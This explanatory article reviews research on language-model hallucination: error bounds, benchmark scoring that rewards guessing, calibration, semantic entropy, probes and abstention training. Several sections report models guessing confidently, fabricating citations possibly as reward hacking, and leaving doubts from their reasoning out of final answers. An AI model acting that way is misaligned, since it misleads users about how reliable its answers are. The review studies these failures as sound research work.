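A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also about 0.997.

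The proof deals separately with false statements that the model accepts and valid ones that it rejects. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, and the model accepts it only if the probability of writing it is above 1/|E|, which is twice that share. Wrongly accepted statements therefore add at least twice as much to the writing errors as to the test errors.

Valid statements make up only half the test, so those the model rejects are twice as common in real text as in the test. A calibrated model writes low-probability statements about as often as they occur in real text. But it gives each valid statement in this group a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they can make up no more than |V|/|E| of its output. The rest of its low-probability output must be errors.

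Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model wrote high-probability statements too often or too rarely, rescaling their probabilities would improve its predictions, and pretraining optimizes for better predictions. But a finished chatbot need not stay calibrated in this sense. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem because δ is then close to 1. In an earlier version of the paper, OpenAI points out that a system made of a database of answers and a calculator could avoid hallucinating entirely if it said "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem therefore doesn't show that hallucinations are inevitable in the products people use.

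### Facts that appear only once

Models can learn spelling and grammar from patterns, but they can't infer a stranger's birthday that way. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive that a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

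The share of facts that appear only once estimates how much is missing from the text, based on a method devised by Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthday mentions in a large body of text are about people whose birthdays appear there only once, then about a fifth of new mentions from the same source will probably be about people whose birthdays don't appear there at all. The model's errors don't have to be about the facts that appear once. In their supplement, Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that gets every fact it has seen right, even those it has seen only once, and guesses only about the others. Its error rate is close to the bound.

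The exact version includes deductions for the number of possible answers and the number of training examples, N:

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. If s is 20%, there are 364 wrong dates, δ is 0 and there are a billion training examples, the lower limit on the error rate is about 19%. With a million examples, it is about 8%.

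The bound assumes that users' questions have the same mix of subjects as the training text, and that each fact has one fixed wording. It does not cover facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, which models rarely get wrong. It also does not explain why models invent references to books and articles, since most publications are mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

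### How later training changes calibration

OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its answers. Before this training, the model's confidence in its multiple-choice answers closely matched how often it was right, but afterward the match was much weaker.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in open-ended answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 evaluations, nearly all pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, including small ones with fewer than a billion parameters. Many of the models trained further as assistants were poorly calibrated, and typically overconfident.

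To see which stage of training caused the change, the researchers compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The pretrained version and one that had also learned to imitate sample answers were fairly well calibrated. A third version, which had then learned from preferences between answers, was significantly miscalibrated. The researchers argue that pretraining and imitation both reward accurate probabilities, while preference training doesn't. For example, if a model is 70% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time, lowering its confidence improves its score in pretraining and imitation.

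Preference training is not the only possible cause. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that imitation training can also harm calibration. Label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less extreme probabilities, reduced the damage with little loss of accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had tested these assistants only in a chat format, so the format might be partly responsible. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), such models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

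Step-by-step reasoning can instead make models underconfident. When Nakkiran and colleagues had pretrained models reason through maths problems, the most common answer was usually right, but its share of the samples was lower than its accuracy.

δ can also rise while errors fall. This happens when later training replaces a model's guesses with "I don't know", because its output then no longer matches the training text. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a well-behaved assistant to be poorly calibrated in their sense. Later training can lead to more abstention or more guessing, depending on what developers reward.

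### Why guessing wins

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 20% chance of being right about an appeal deadline, guessing scores 0.2 points on average, while asking which country the user lives in scores 0. Guessing has the higher expected score whenever there is any chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. But an unhelpful "I don't know" might score 3 or 4 there, while a fair answer with factual errors might score 5 or 6. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same point about four other common tests, including two multiple-choice tests where even a random guess beats abstaining.

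Some tests do reward models for not guessing. BBQ, a test of social bias, describes situations such as a Christian and a Muslim both running from a bombing, and asks who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that we can't know. But such tests get less attention than the main leaderboards, and developers use scores to choose their data, training methods and final models. As a result, developers can unintentionally favour models that guess.

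The classic remedy is to deduct points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with probability p of being right can expect to score

p − L(1 − p)

The expected score from guessing is above 0 only when p, the probability of being right, is greater than t = L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. This is the same kind of threshold as in Chow's reject rule. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. A model that is 60% sure would score 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points on average by guessing, so it should abstain.

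| Penalty L | Answer only if confidence is above | Expected score for guessing at 60% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Guess |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Guess |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Abstain |

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question, because a made-up acronym usually does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question itself. An unsure model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do in exams that deduct marks. They would add these rules to the main benchmarks instead of creating more specialist hallucination tests that may not count towards leaderboard rankings.

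### Testing a simple check with and without stated rules

Kalai and colleagues tested whether stated rules change which methods look worthwhile, using the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 at default settings. Each model answered each question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't.

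The table shows the average score per question without the check and then with it. With no penalty, the score is plain accuracy.

| Model | Rule unstated, no penalty | Rule unstated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
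| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the prompt didn't state a rule, the check lowered every model's accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 7 percentage points, but the scores imply that the check also cut its wrong answers from about 44% of all questions to 14%. A developer would reject the check if they looked only at accuracy, but would probably adopt it if they counted errors.

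When the prompt stated the rule, the check helped every model with or without a penalty. But abstaining was pointless without a penalty, so the researchers used a different check there, in which the model picked the better of its two answers. The small accuracy gains in that case therefore come from a second attempt at the question and don't show that abstaining can improve accuracy.

Stating the rule also helped without the check. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. In all but one case, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. Under the stated rule, a penalty of 3 makes answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence, but the negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were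 right.

In a separate test of two smaller OpenAI models, the instructions changed which model ranked higher. With no scoring rule in the prompt, the pattern matched OpenAI's earlier figures: o4-mini was more accurate (20.6% against 16.0%) because GPT-5-mini abstained on most questions. When told that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and overtook o4-mini, with 21.8% right against 20.2%, but its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Comparing the two runs suggests that fewer than one in ten of its extra answers was right, so it had been abstaining mostly on questions it would have got wrong.

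### Counting wrong guesses separately

Some newer benchmarks already penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100, and abstaining neither raises nor lowers it. When the test launched in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points.

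The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't get right. It shows how a model responds when it lacks the answer. Unlike selective risk, it leaves right answers out of the total and includes abstentions. In an April 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy (57%), but a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate (17%).

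The two measures still favoured different models in early December 2026. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision that removed the questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest main score (67). Those figures imply that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of the questions it did not get right. Gemini 4 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

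Like selective risk, this rate can be low because a model abstains too much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of only 8%. The main score avoids this problem, since never answering earns 0, but it subtracts as much for an error as it adds for a right answer. Someone who needs 90% certainty would need a higher penalty for errors and might rank the models differently.

### Which errors the argument explains

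The argument is strongest for rare facts. If a model has no information about the abbreviation PGGB and gets no reward for saying so, the incentive is to invent an expansion. Scoring by accuracy alone also encourages too much detail, because a test whose correct answer is "30 September" gives no credit for "sometime in autumn".

The scoring argument applies to underspecified questions, but Theorem 1 does not. The theorem covers only errors that can be judged from the question and answer alone. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobiles. Neither the question nor the answer shows the mistake. The appeal deadline is similar. A test that gives no credit for a clarifying question still discourages asking, which could help explain why Su and Cardie's models almost never asked. But a penalty for errors would help only if the model could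 detect that "30 days" might be wrong for this user.

The car wash question is harder to explain by incentives. The right response is to recommend driving, not to abstain, and a model that assigns 95% probability to "walk" would still answer even with a penalty of 9 for wrong answers. The mistake is closer to what Kalai and colleagues call a "poor model", one that represents a task badly even though the task has a learnable pattern. Their simplest example is an old kind of program that predicts each word from only the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", the program uses only "out of", which doesn't indicate whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If half the sentences are about men, it must be wrong at least half the time.

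Letter counting is a more recent example. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. The related reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly found one. Language models process tokens instead of single letters, so a model that answers immediately has a poor representation of the problem. The car wash models, by contrast, did consider the purpose of the trip but gave it too little weight. Unfamiliar questions may also contribute. Some models fail when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, and OpenAI suggests this is because such questions are rare in their training text.

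### Objections and missing evidence

Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* accepts that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations but objects that they would harm the user experience. People may abandon a chatbot that often declines to answer. Open rubrics partly address this by letting a model guess when the stakes are low, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. The developer would still have to choose a default, and a high one would withhold many correct answers. A short clarifying question may be more welcome than a refusal when the user can supply the missing fact.

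Penalties also help only if a model has some idea which of its answers are doubtful. The model described by Yona, Geva and Matias, which is 60% confident in everything, would have to abstain on every question if the penalty for a wrong answer were 3 points. Better scoring would expose that weakness but would not by itself make the model's confidence more informative.

It is also unclear how much of the guessing in today's models comes from rewards. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested this by putting 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to open models at several stages of training. Citation fabrication rose from 4.8% in pretrained models to 56.7% after further training. Asking for citations in the prompt sharply increased fabrication in the further-trained models but not in most of the pretrained ones. A simple scorer based only on surface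 features of citations rated the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

These results fit the idea that training rewards answers that look well supported. But before collecting the data, Naboulsi had also predicted that further training would increase fabrication most where it was most tempting, and this didn't happen. Models that have learned to follow instructions might invent citations simply because users ask for them. The AI judge also sometimes failed to confirm that real works existed, so some of the measured fabrication rates may be too high. Naboulsi concludes that reward is a possible cause, but that proving it would require changing the reward during training.

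Kalai and colleagues added a check to finished models and showed that the choice of scoring rule affects how good the check looks. *I-CALM* (2026), which encourages models to abstain when they are unsure, also leaves the models unchanged. Neither study can show that new scoring rules on the main leaderboards would change the models that companies release.

Recent releases don't settle the question. GPT-5-mini abstains far more than o4-mini even though this lowers its accuracy on SimpleQA, so developers can reduce guessing even while most benchmarks reward it. Anthropic has reported a score for Claude Opus 4.6 that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which suggests that some developers already pay attention to errors. The best scores on AA-Omniscience have risen a lot since its launch, but the best accuracy has also risen. A model that knows more will score higher even if it guesses just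 as often when it doesn't know the answer.

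## Whether the model's own signals reveal a bad answer

A model's unprompted hedges are a poor guide to which of its answers are doubtful. In the experiment with missing subjects, they separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. Researchers have studied four other signals: the probabilities the model computes for its words, the agreement among its repeated answers, the confidence it states when asked, and its internal states (the numbers it computes while processing a question).

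Word probabilities are the signal that takes the least extra computation, because the model already computes them. If it gives "30" a probability of 0.60, and then gives "days" a probability of 0.99, the whole answer "30 days" has a probability of 0.60 × 0.99, or about 0.59. A long answer multiplies many such numbers and always looks improbable, so researchers often average the logarithms of the probabilities instead, though the result still depends on the wording.

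### Agreement among repeated answers

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoided this problem by comparing meanings. They sampled ten answers to each question and used a language model to group them, putting two answers together if each implied the other. They then calculated the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are:

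semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of group c, and the sum runs over all the groups. A simpler version works almost as well and doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, because it uses the share of answers in group c as p(c).

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France ten times and replies "Paris" five times, "It's Paris" three times and "France's capital Paris" twice. These answers all mean the same thing, so their semantic entropy, which is calculated after grouping answers by meaning, is 0. Counting them as three different answers would give an entropy of 1.03, which suggests doubt. Answers can also look alike but mean different things. When asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. These differ by one letter, but a six-to-four split between them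 would give a semantic entropy of 0.67.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy based on wording scored 0.69, as did asking the model whether its answer was true. The models tested, Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, are now old. Kalai and colleagues tested a use of the same idea that takes less compute, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers differ.

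Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong when some are more specific than others. Llama 2 gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital service as 1 October 1998 in some samples and as 1998 in others. The method counted these as different meanings and flagged the answer as doubtful, although the two dates are compatible.

A more serious limit, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method does not detect errors a model makes consistently. Underspecified questions can also produce misleadingly low uncertainty scores. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that common measures of uncertainty gave lower scores to ambiguous questions than to questions the models got wrong, because a model can settle on one interpretation and repeat it. If a model answers the appeal question with "30 days" ten times out of ten, its semantic entropy is 0, even though it has no information about which country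 the user lives in.

### Telling a wrong answer from an unanswerable question

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested whether one signal can detect both wrong answers and questions the model shouldn't answer. The study used five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Most responded to 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions from a collection called SelfAware. This produced three classes of questions: answered correctly, answered wrongly, and unanswerable.

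Wagner then trained simple classifiers on two kinds of signal. The first was the model's output confidence, measured by the average log-probability of its answer and how widely it spread its probability over possible first words. The second was the model's internal state just after it read the question, before it wrote anything. A classifier trained on this internal state is called a probe. The table gives the AUROC on questions held out of training.

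| Signal and what it had to predict | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence: is the answer right? | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Output confidence: is the question answerable? | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Probe: is the answer right? | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Probe: is the question answerable? | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

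Output confidence was a fair guide to whether an answer was right but a poor guide to whether the question was answerable. Measured in standard deviations from the overall average, Gemma 2's mean output confidence was 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for unanswerable questions, so low confidence didn't distinguish wrong answers from unanswerable questions. The probe's answerability score did distinguish them, averaging 0.90 for right answers, 0.86 for wrong answers and −0.90 for unanswerable questions on the same scale.

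The figures in the second row are low partly because the models were inaccurate. They got only 28–42% of the answerable questions right, so most of their answers to those questions were wrong, and confidence in wrong answers looks like confidence on unanswerable questions. If confidence separated right answers from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.8, but separated wrong answers from them only at chance, the combined AUROC would be 0.59 for a model that got 30% of the answerable questions right and 0.77 for one that got 90% right. Output confidence might therefore do better in a more capable model even if nothing else changed.

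The probe's near-perfect scores are also less impressive than they look, because SelfAware's unanswerable questions, many of them philosophical, use different words from its answerable ones. A classifier given only the words of each question, with no language model involved, reached 0.87. Asking the models directly also worked for some of them. When Wagner asked whether they could answer each question correctly, the probability of "yes" gave an AUROC of 0.88 for Gemma 2 and 0.81 for Llama, but only 0.59–0.66 for the Qwen models.

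A harder test used CREPE, a collection of real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of them rest on a false premise. Wagner took 500 of these and 500 sound ones. Because both kinds come from the same forum, the wording is a weaker clue to which is which, and the word-only classifier fell to 0.59. Classifiers trained on output confidence scored 0.50–0.58, so the models answered questions with false premises about as confidently as sound ones. The probes fell to 0.69–0.73. A simpler method, which uses only the difference between the average internal states of the two groups, scored slightly higher, at 0.74–0.78.

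When asked directly whether a question rested on a false premise, four models scored 0.64–0.67 and the fifth scored 0.43, which is worse than chance. The internal states therefore still held some information that was missing from the answers, but much less than the SelfAware results suggested.

How much a probe adds also depends on what researchers compare it with. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined several output signals into a strong error detector. Adding internal states raised its AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple choice. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.693 for a very simple internal measure based on 50 labelled examples, well above the score for word probabilities alone. Both studies test whether an answer is right, so they don't contradict Wagner's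 finding about answerability. But Wagner's classifier for output confidence used only two measurements and no repeated answers, and a stronger one might narrow the gap.

### Using the probe to decide when to challenge a premise

Wagner tested whether telling Llama 3.1 8B to look for false premises would help. The test used 120 questions with false premises and 120 sound ones, none of which the probe had seen in training. With the ordinary prompt, the model never explicitly challenged a premise, but that prompt asked for an answer in a few words, which left little room for a challenge. When told to point out any false assumption, the model challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions. It objected to one sound question by falsely claiming that "Neosporin is not an antibiotic".

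Wagner then used the probe as a gate, giving the model the premise-checking prompt only when the question had a low answerability score. The random gate in the table applied the prompt to a randomly chosen 35% of questions, the same share as the probe gate.

| Policy | False premises challenged, Llama 8B | Sound questions challenged, Llama 8B | False premises challenged, Qwen 7B | Sound questions challenged, Qwen 7B |
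|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always check | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| Random gate | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| Probe gate | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

With equal numbers of sound and unsound questions, the gate raised the share of Llama's challenges aimed at a false premise from 56% to 75%. That is a smaller gain than the tripling of precision the paper describes. On the forum, where about a quarter of questions have a false premise, the same challenge rates would raise the share from 30% to 50%. Half the challenges would still be mistaken, and the gated model would miss 58% of the false premises.

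A model that challenges a false premise also has to correct it. Wagner used an automatic check to compare Llama's explicit challenges with reference corrections, and only 53% matched. The check missed some valid paraphrases, so the true figure may be higher, but other challenges replaced one false claim with another.

### Setting separate limits for two kinds of error

Because output confidence and the probe detect different problems, Wagner also tested a policy with two thresholds. The model answers only if its answerability score and its output confidence are both high enough, and otherwise abstains.

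The policy could let the model answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the answerable questions it would get wrong. Wagner chose the thresholds on one set of questions, checked on a second set that both limits held with 90% statistical confidence, and measured the results on a third. "Coverage" is used more narrowly here than usual, to mean the share of the questions the model would get right that it still answers.

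For Llama 8B, the two-threshold policy met both limits with 75% coverage, compared with 31% for a threshold on output confidence alone. These percentages come from 16 test questions, so they represent 12 and 5 right answers. A formula that merged the two signals into one score kept 13, so it is at least as good for a developer who only wants to keep right answers, but it doesn't show whether low answerability or low confidence caused an abstention. With two thresholds, a system could ask for missing information when answerability is low and express doubt when confidence is low, though the study didn't test such replies.

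The policy also passed the check on Qwen2.5-14B, with a coverage of 47%, but failed on the other three of the five models. According to the paper, no other policy passed on Qwen2.5-14B, but its detailed results show that a threshold on answerability alone also passed, with a coverage of 35%. When Wagner repeated the whole procedure with 100 random divisions of the questions, the two-threshold policy passed 68 times on Llama and 18 times on Gemma 2. The limit was generous, since it allowed up to half of all wrong answers through. No policy with a stricter limit passed on any model, partly because each check contained only about 20 wrong answers.

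### Wrong answers with high confidence

A confidence threshold can't stop an error the model makes with high confidence. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors on questions a model could answer correctly. They asked each question six times to find those the model consistently got right, then made a seemingly trivial change to the prompt. Some answers became wrong, and some of those had a high computed probability. The researchers call these cases CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence".

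In one Mistral model, two different changes to the prompt produced overlapping sets of these confident errors. On quiz questions the overlap was 36%, against 8% expected by chance, so the errors were not random. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* tested three methods that withhold uncertain answers, and all three let many of the errors through in each of six models. Comparing repeated answers did worst. A method based on probes did better on these cases, but *HACK* (2025) reports that some remedies that work well on average fail disproportionately on these confident errors.

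The car wash question is similar. The models had the relevant fact, but some still gave "walk" a far higher probability than "drive", so a rule that withholds low-confidence answers would not have withheld that advice.

Text supplied with a question can also make a wrong answer look more certain. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, asked Qwen2.5-7B who the president of the United States was. With no other text, the model gave the outdated answer "Joe Biden", and the first token had a raw score of 30.6. When the prompt falsely stated that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the model named him, and the first token's score rose to 45.3. When the prompt neutrally instructed the model to think about who had won, it replied that it didn't know, and the top score was only 23.3.

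Softmax, the formula that converts raw scores into probabilities, makes the first two cases look more alike. Among the five tokens listed for each case, the top one has a probability of about 98% for Biden, nearly 100% for the invented president and 87% for the reply that admitted ignorance. A user who saw these numbers would have the most reason to trust the answer that named an invented president.

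In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They had another model rewrite passages to support plausible but wrong answers, then looked at questions that a tested model mostly answered correctly without a passage and mostly got wrong with a rewritten one. The model's measured uncertainty on these questions fell when it was given the false passage, even though the conflict with its own knowledge should have raised it.

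The prompt told the models to answer only from the sources provided, so they were following instructions when they relied on a false passage. Their low uncertainty reflected how clearly the passage supported an answer, not whether it was true. The same problem could arise when a lookup tool labels a fund's change in assets "growth", since a model can copy the wrong figure with high certainty.

Probes also did better than word probabilities here, but the size of the improvement varied. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe that Zhou and colleagues tested reached an AUROC of 0.79 on questions about popular misconceptions, compared with 0.59 for word probabilities. On quiz questions, the probe reached 0.81 and word probabilities reached 0.77.

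A model's internal states do not always reveal that its answer is false. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found that these states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, rather than whether its answer is true. One type of false answer produced internal states that largely overlapped with those of true answers, and standard detection methods failed on it. Another type formed distinct clusters and was easier to detect.

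### What stated confidence measures

The simplest way for a user to gauge a model's confidence is to ask how sure it is. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) examined what the reply means. A model answered a question and stated its confidence. Later, it was shown its answer and had to either commit (show the answer to an imaginary user) or abstain. The model didn't know about this second step when it stated its confidence.

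In tests of eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, stated confidence predicted whether a model would commit to its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for commitment than for correctness, and the gap was similar in models that reason before answering. When word probabilities were the predictor instead, the average gap was close to zero.

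Stated confidence could predict abstention better than correctness even if it were a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness, because the model might simply abstain whenever that estimate was low. Kumaran tested this explanation in the four non-reasoning models by removing the part of stated confidence that word probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted whether the model would answer or abstain, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49. The test assumes that word probabilities capture most of the information in the model's confidence about correctness. That is reasonable for these models but less so for reasoning models, whose signs of uncertainty may be spread over a long chain of text.

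The internal states of Gemma 4 showed the same pattern. Just after the model had answered, a probe could predict its later decision to answer or abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but could predict whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.66. So a stated confidence of 90% may partly indicate that the model would give a user the same answer. It is still somewhat informative about correctness, since all the models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

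Some frontier models look better on *ConfidenceBench*, a private set of 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered each question three times, stating a probability with each answer.

The main measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. An answer given with 90% confidence contributes 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A model gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually assigns to its answer. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.1875.

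Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103 (lower is better), GPT-5 scored 0.117, and a human tester with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Claude was right 76% of the time, so it would have scored 0.182 if it had stated 76% confidence in every answer. It scored much better than that, so its confidence did distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Five of the models scored worse than the random-guessing figure, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst at 0.367, although it was one of the newest. But a model can score worse than random guessing even when its confidence is of some use. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, was right 67% of the time and scored 0.191, slightly worse than random guessing. A model with the same accuracy that always reported 67% confidence would score 0.22.

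A quarter of the questions were "unknowable", such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The better models usually stated about 25% for these, the figure the prompt gave for a random guess. This shows that frontier models can report low confidence when they obviously can't know a fact. Including these questions may also have made a good score easier to get, because telling a kiosk question from a calculation takes little insight. Nothing in the appeal question makes it similarly obvious that a model might not know the answer.

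The multiple-choice format probably helped too. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) asked GPT-4-era models the same factual questions with and without answer options. GPT-4o's expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.45 without options and 0.04 when it chose from four. In one answer without options, a model named Geoffrey Hinton, with 93% confidence, as the recipient of an award that went to Michio Sugeno. On an easier set of questions, however, the options made GPT-4o's calibration slightly worse.

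### What is known about frontier models

Newer results on stated confidence vary widely by task. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. On average, it gave itself a 62% chance of resolving each one, but it resolved 10%. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351, while stating 10% every time would have scored about 0.09. The estimates were still somewhat useful for choosing which problems to try, with an AUROC of 0.71 (0.5 is chance), though that figure is uncertain because there were only about nine successes.

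Confidence was also a mixed guide to accuracy in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), which tested chart reading. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 98% stated confidence and was right 97% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was equally confident but right only 84% of the time, despite its preview version's excellent score on *ConfidenceBench*. Anthropic's Fable 5 was too cautious, with 89% confidence and 97% accuracy. These averages don't show whether a model is less confident on the answers it gets wrong. On maths problems, the smaller commercial models in *When Words Fall Short* (2026) gave only weak warning of wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.64 for GPT-5 mini and 0.58 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

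Much less is known about the internal states of frontier models. Outside researchers can't train probes on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because the companies don't release the models' internal numbers. Wagner makes no claim about models with 70 billion parameters or more, and notes that they may be better at assessing themselves when asked. The companies could run the same test on their own models. They would need to use real questions, including ones like the appeal question that look complete but leave out a deciding fact, because the probes' scores fell so far between SelfAware and CREPE.

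## Training models to ask, abstain or state their confidence

Wagner's probes detected signs inside several models that a question was unanswerable, but the models usually answered it anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports the same mismatch in reasoning models given unsolvable problems. Developers can train models to act on such signs, but some of the training they already use makes models less likely to do so.

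### Reasoning training made abstention rarer

Kirichenko and colleagues measured this effect with *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 datasets. Its unanswerable questions include ones that nobody can answer, ones with false premises, ones whose answers have changed since the model was trained, and matters of opinion. Others are underspecified because the background or the user's intention is unclear. The researchers tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, and mainly report how often each one abstained when it should have.

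Abstention results ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions about unknown facts to nearly zero on medical cases with missing details. Model size hardly mattered, as Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even on maths and science questions, the focus of this training. The researchers had made many of these questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final sentence, and the models often invented the deleted facts. The models sometimes expressed doubts in their written reasoning but left them out of the final answer. Letting one of the models, s1.1, reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the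 same or got worse.

Tülu 3's developers released a copy of the model from each stage of training, and comparing the copies gives a clue to the cause. Imitating sample answers and learning from preferences improved abstention on most kinds of question, but not on those with missing background. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then reduced abstention. This fits the scoring argument, because a model gets no reward for abstaining on a task that always has an answer.

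A small language model classified replies as abstentions or not, and it was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. Small differences between models are therefore unreliable.

### An instruction to abstain, and training that replaces it

Kirichenko and colleagues also wrote a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) describing the situations in which a model shouldn't give a definite answer. With this prompt, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often when they should have, without a significant rise in needless abstention. The researchers still doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying weakness.

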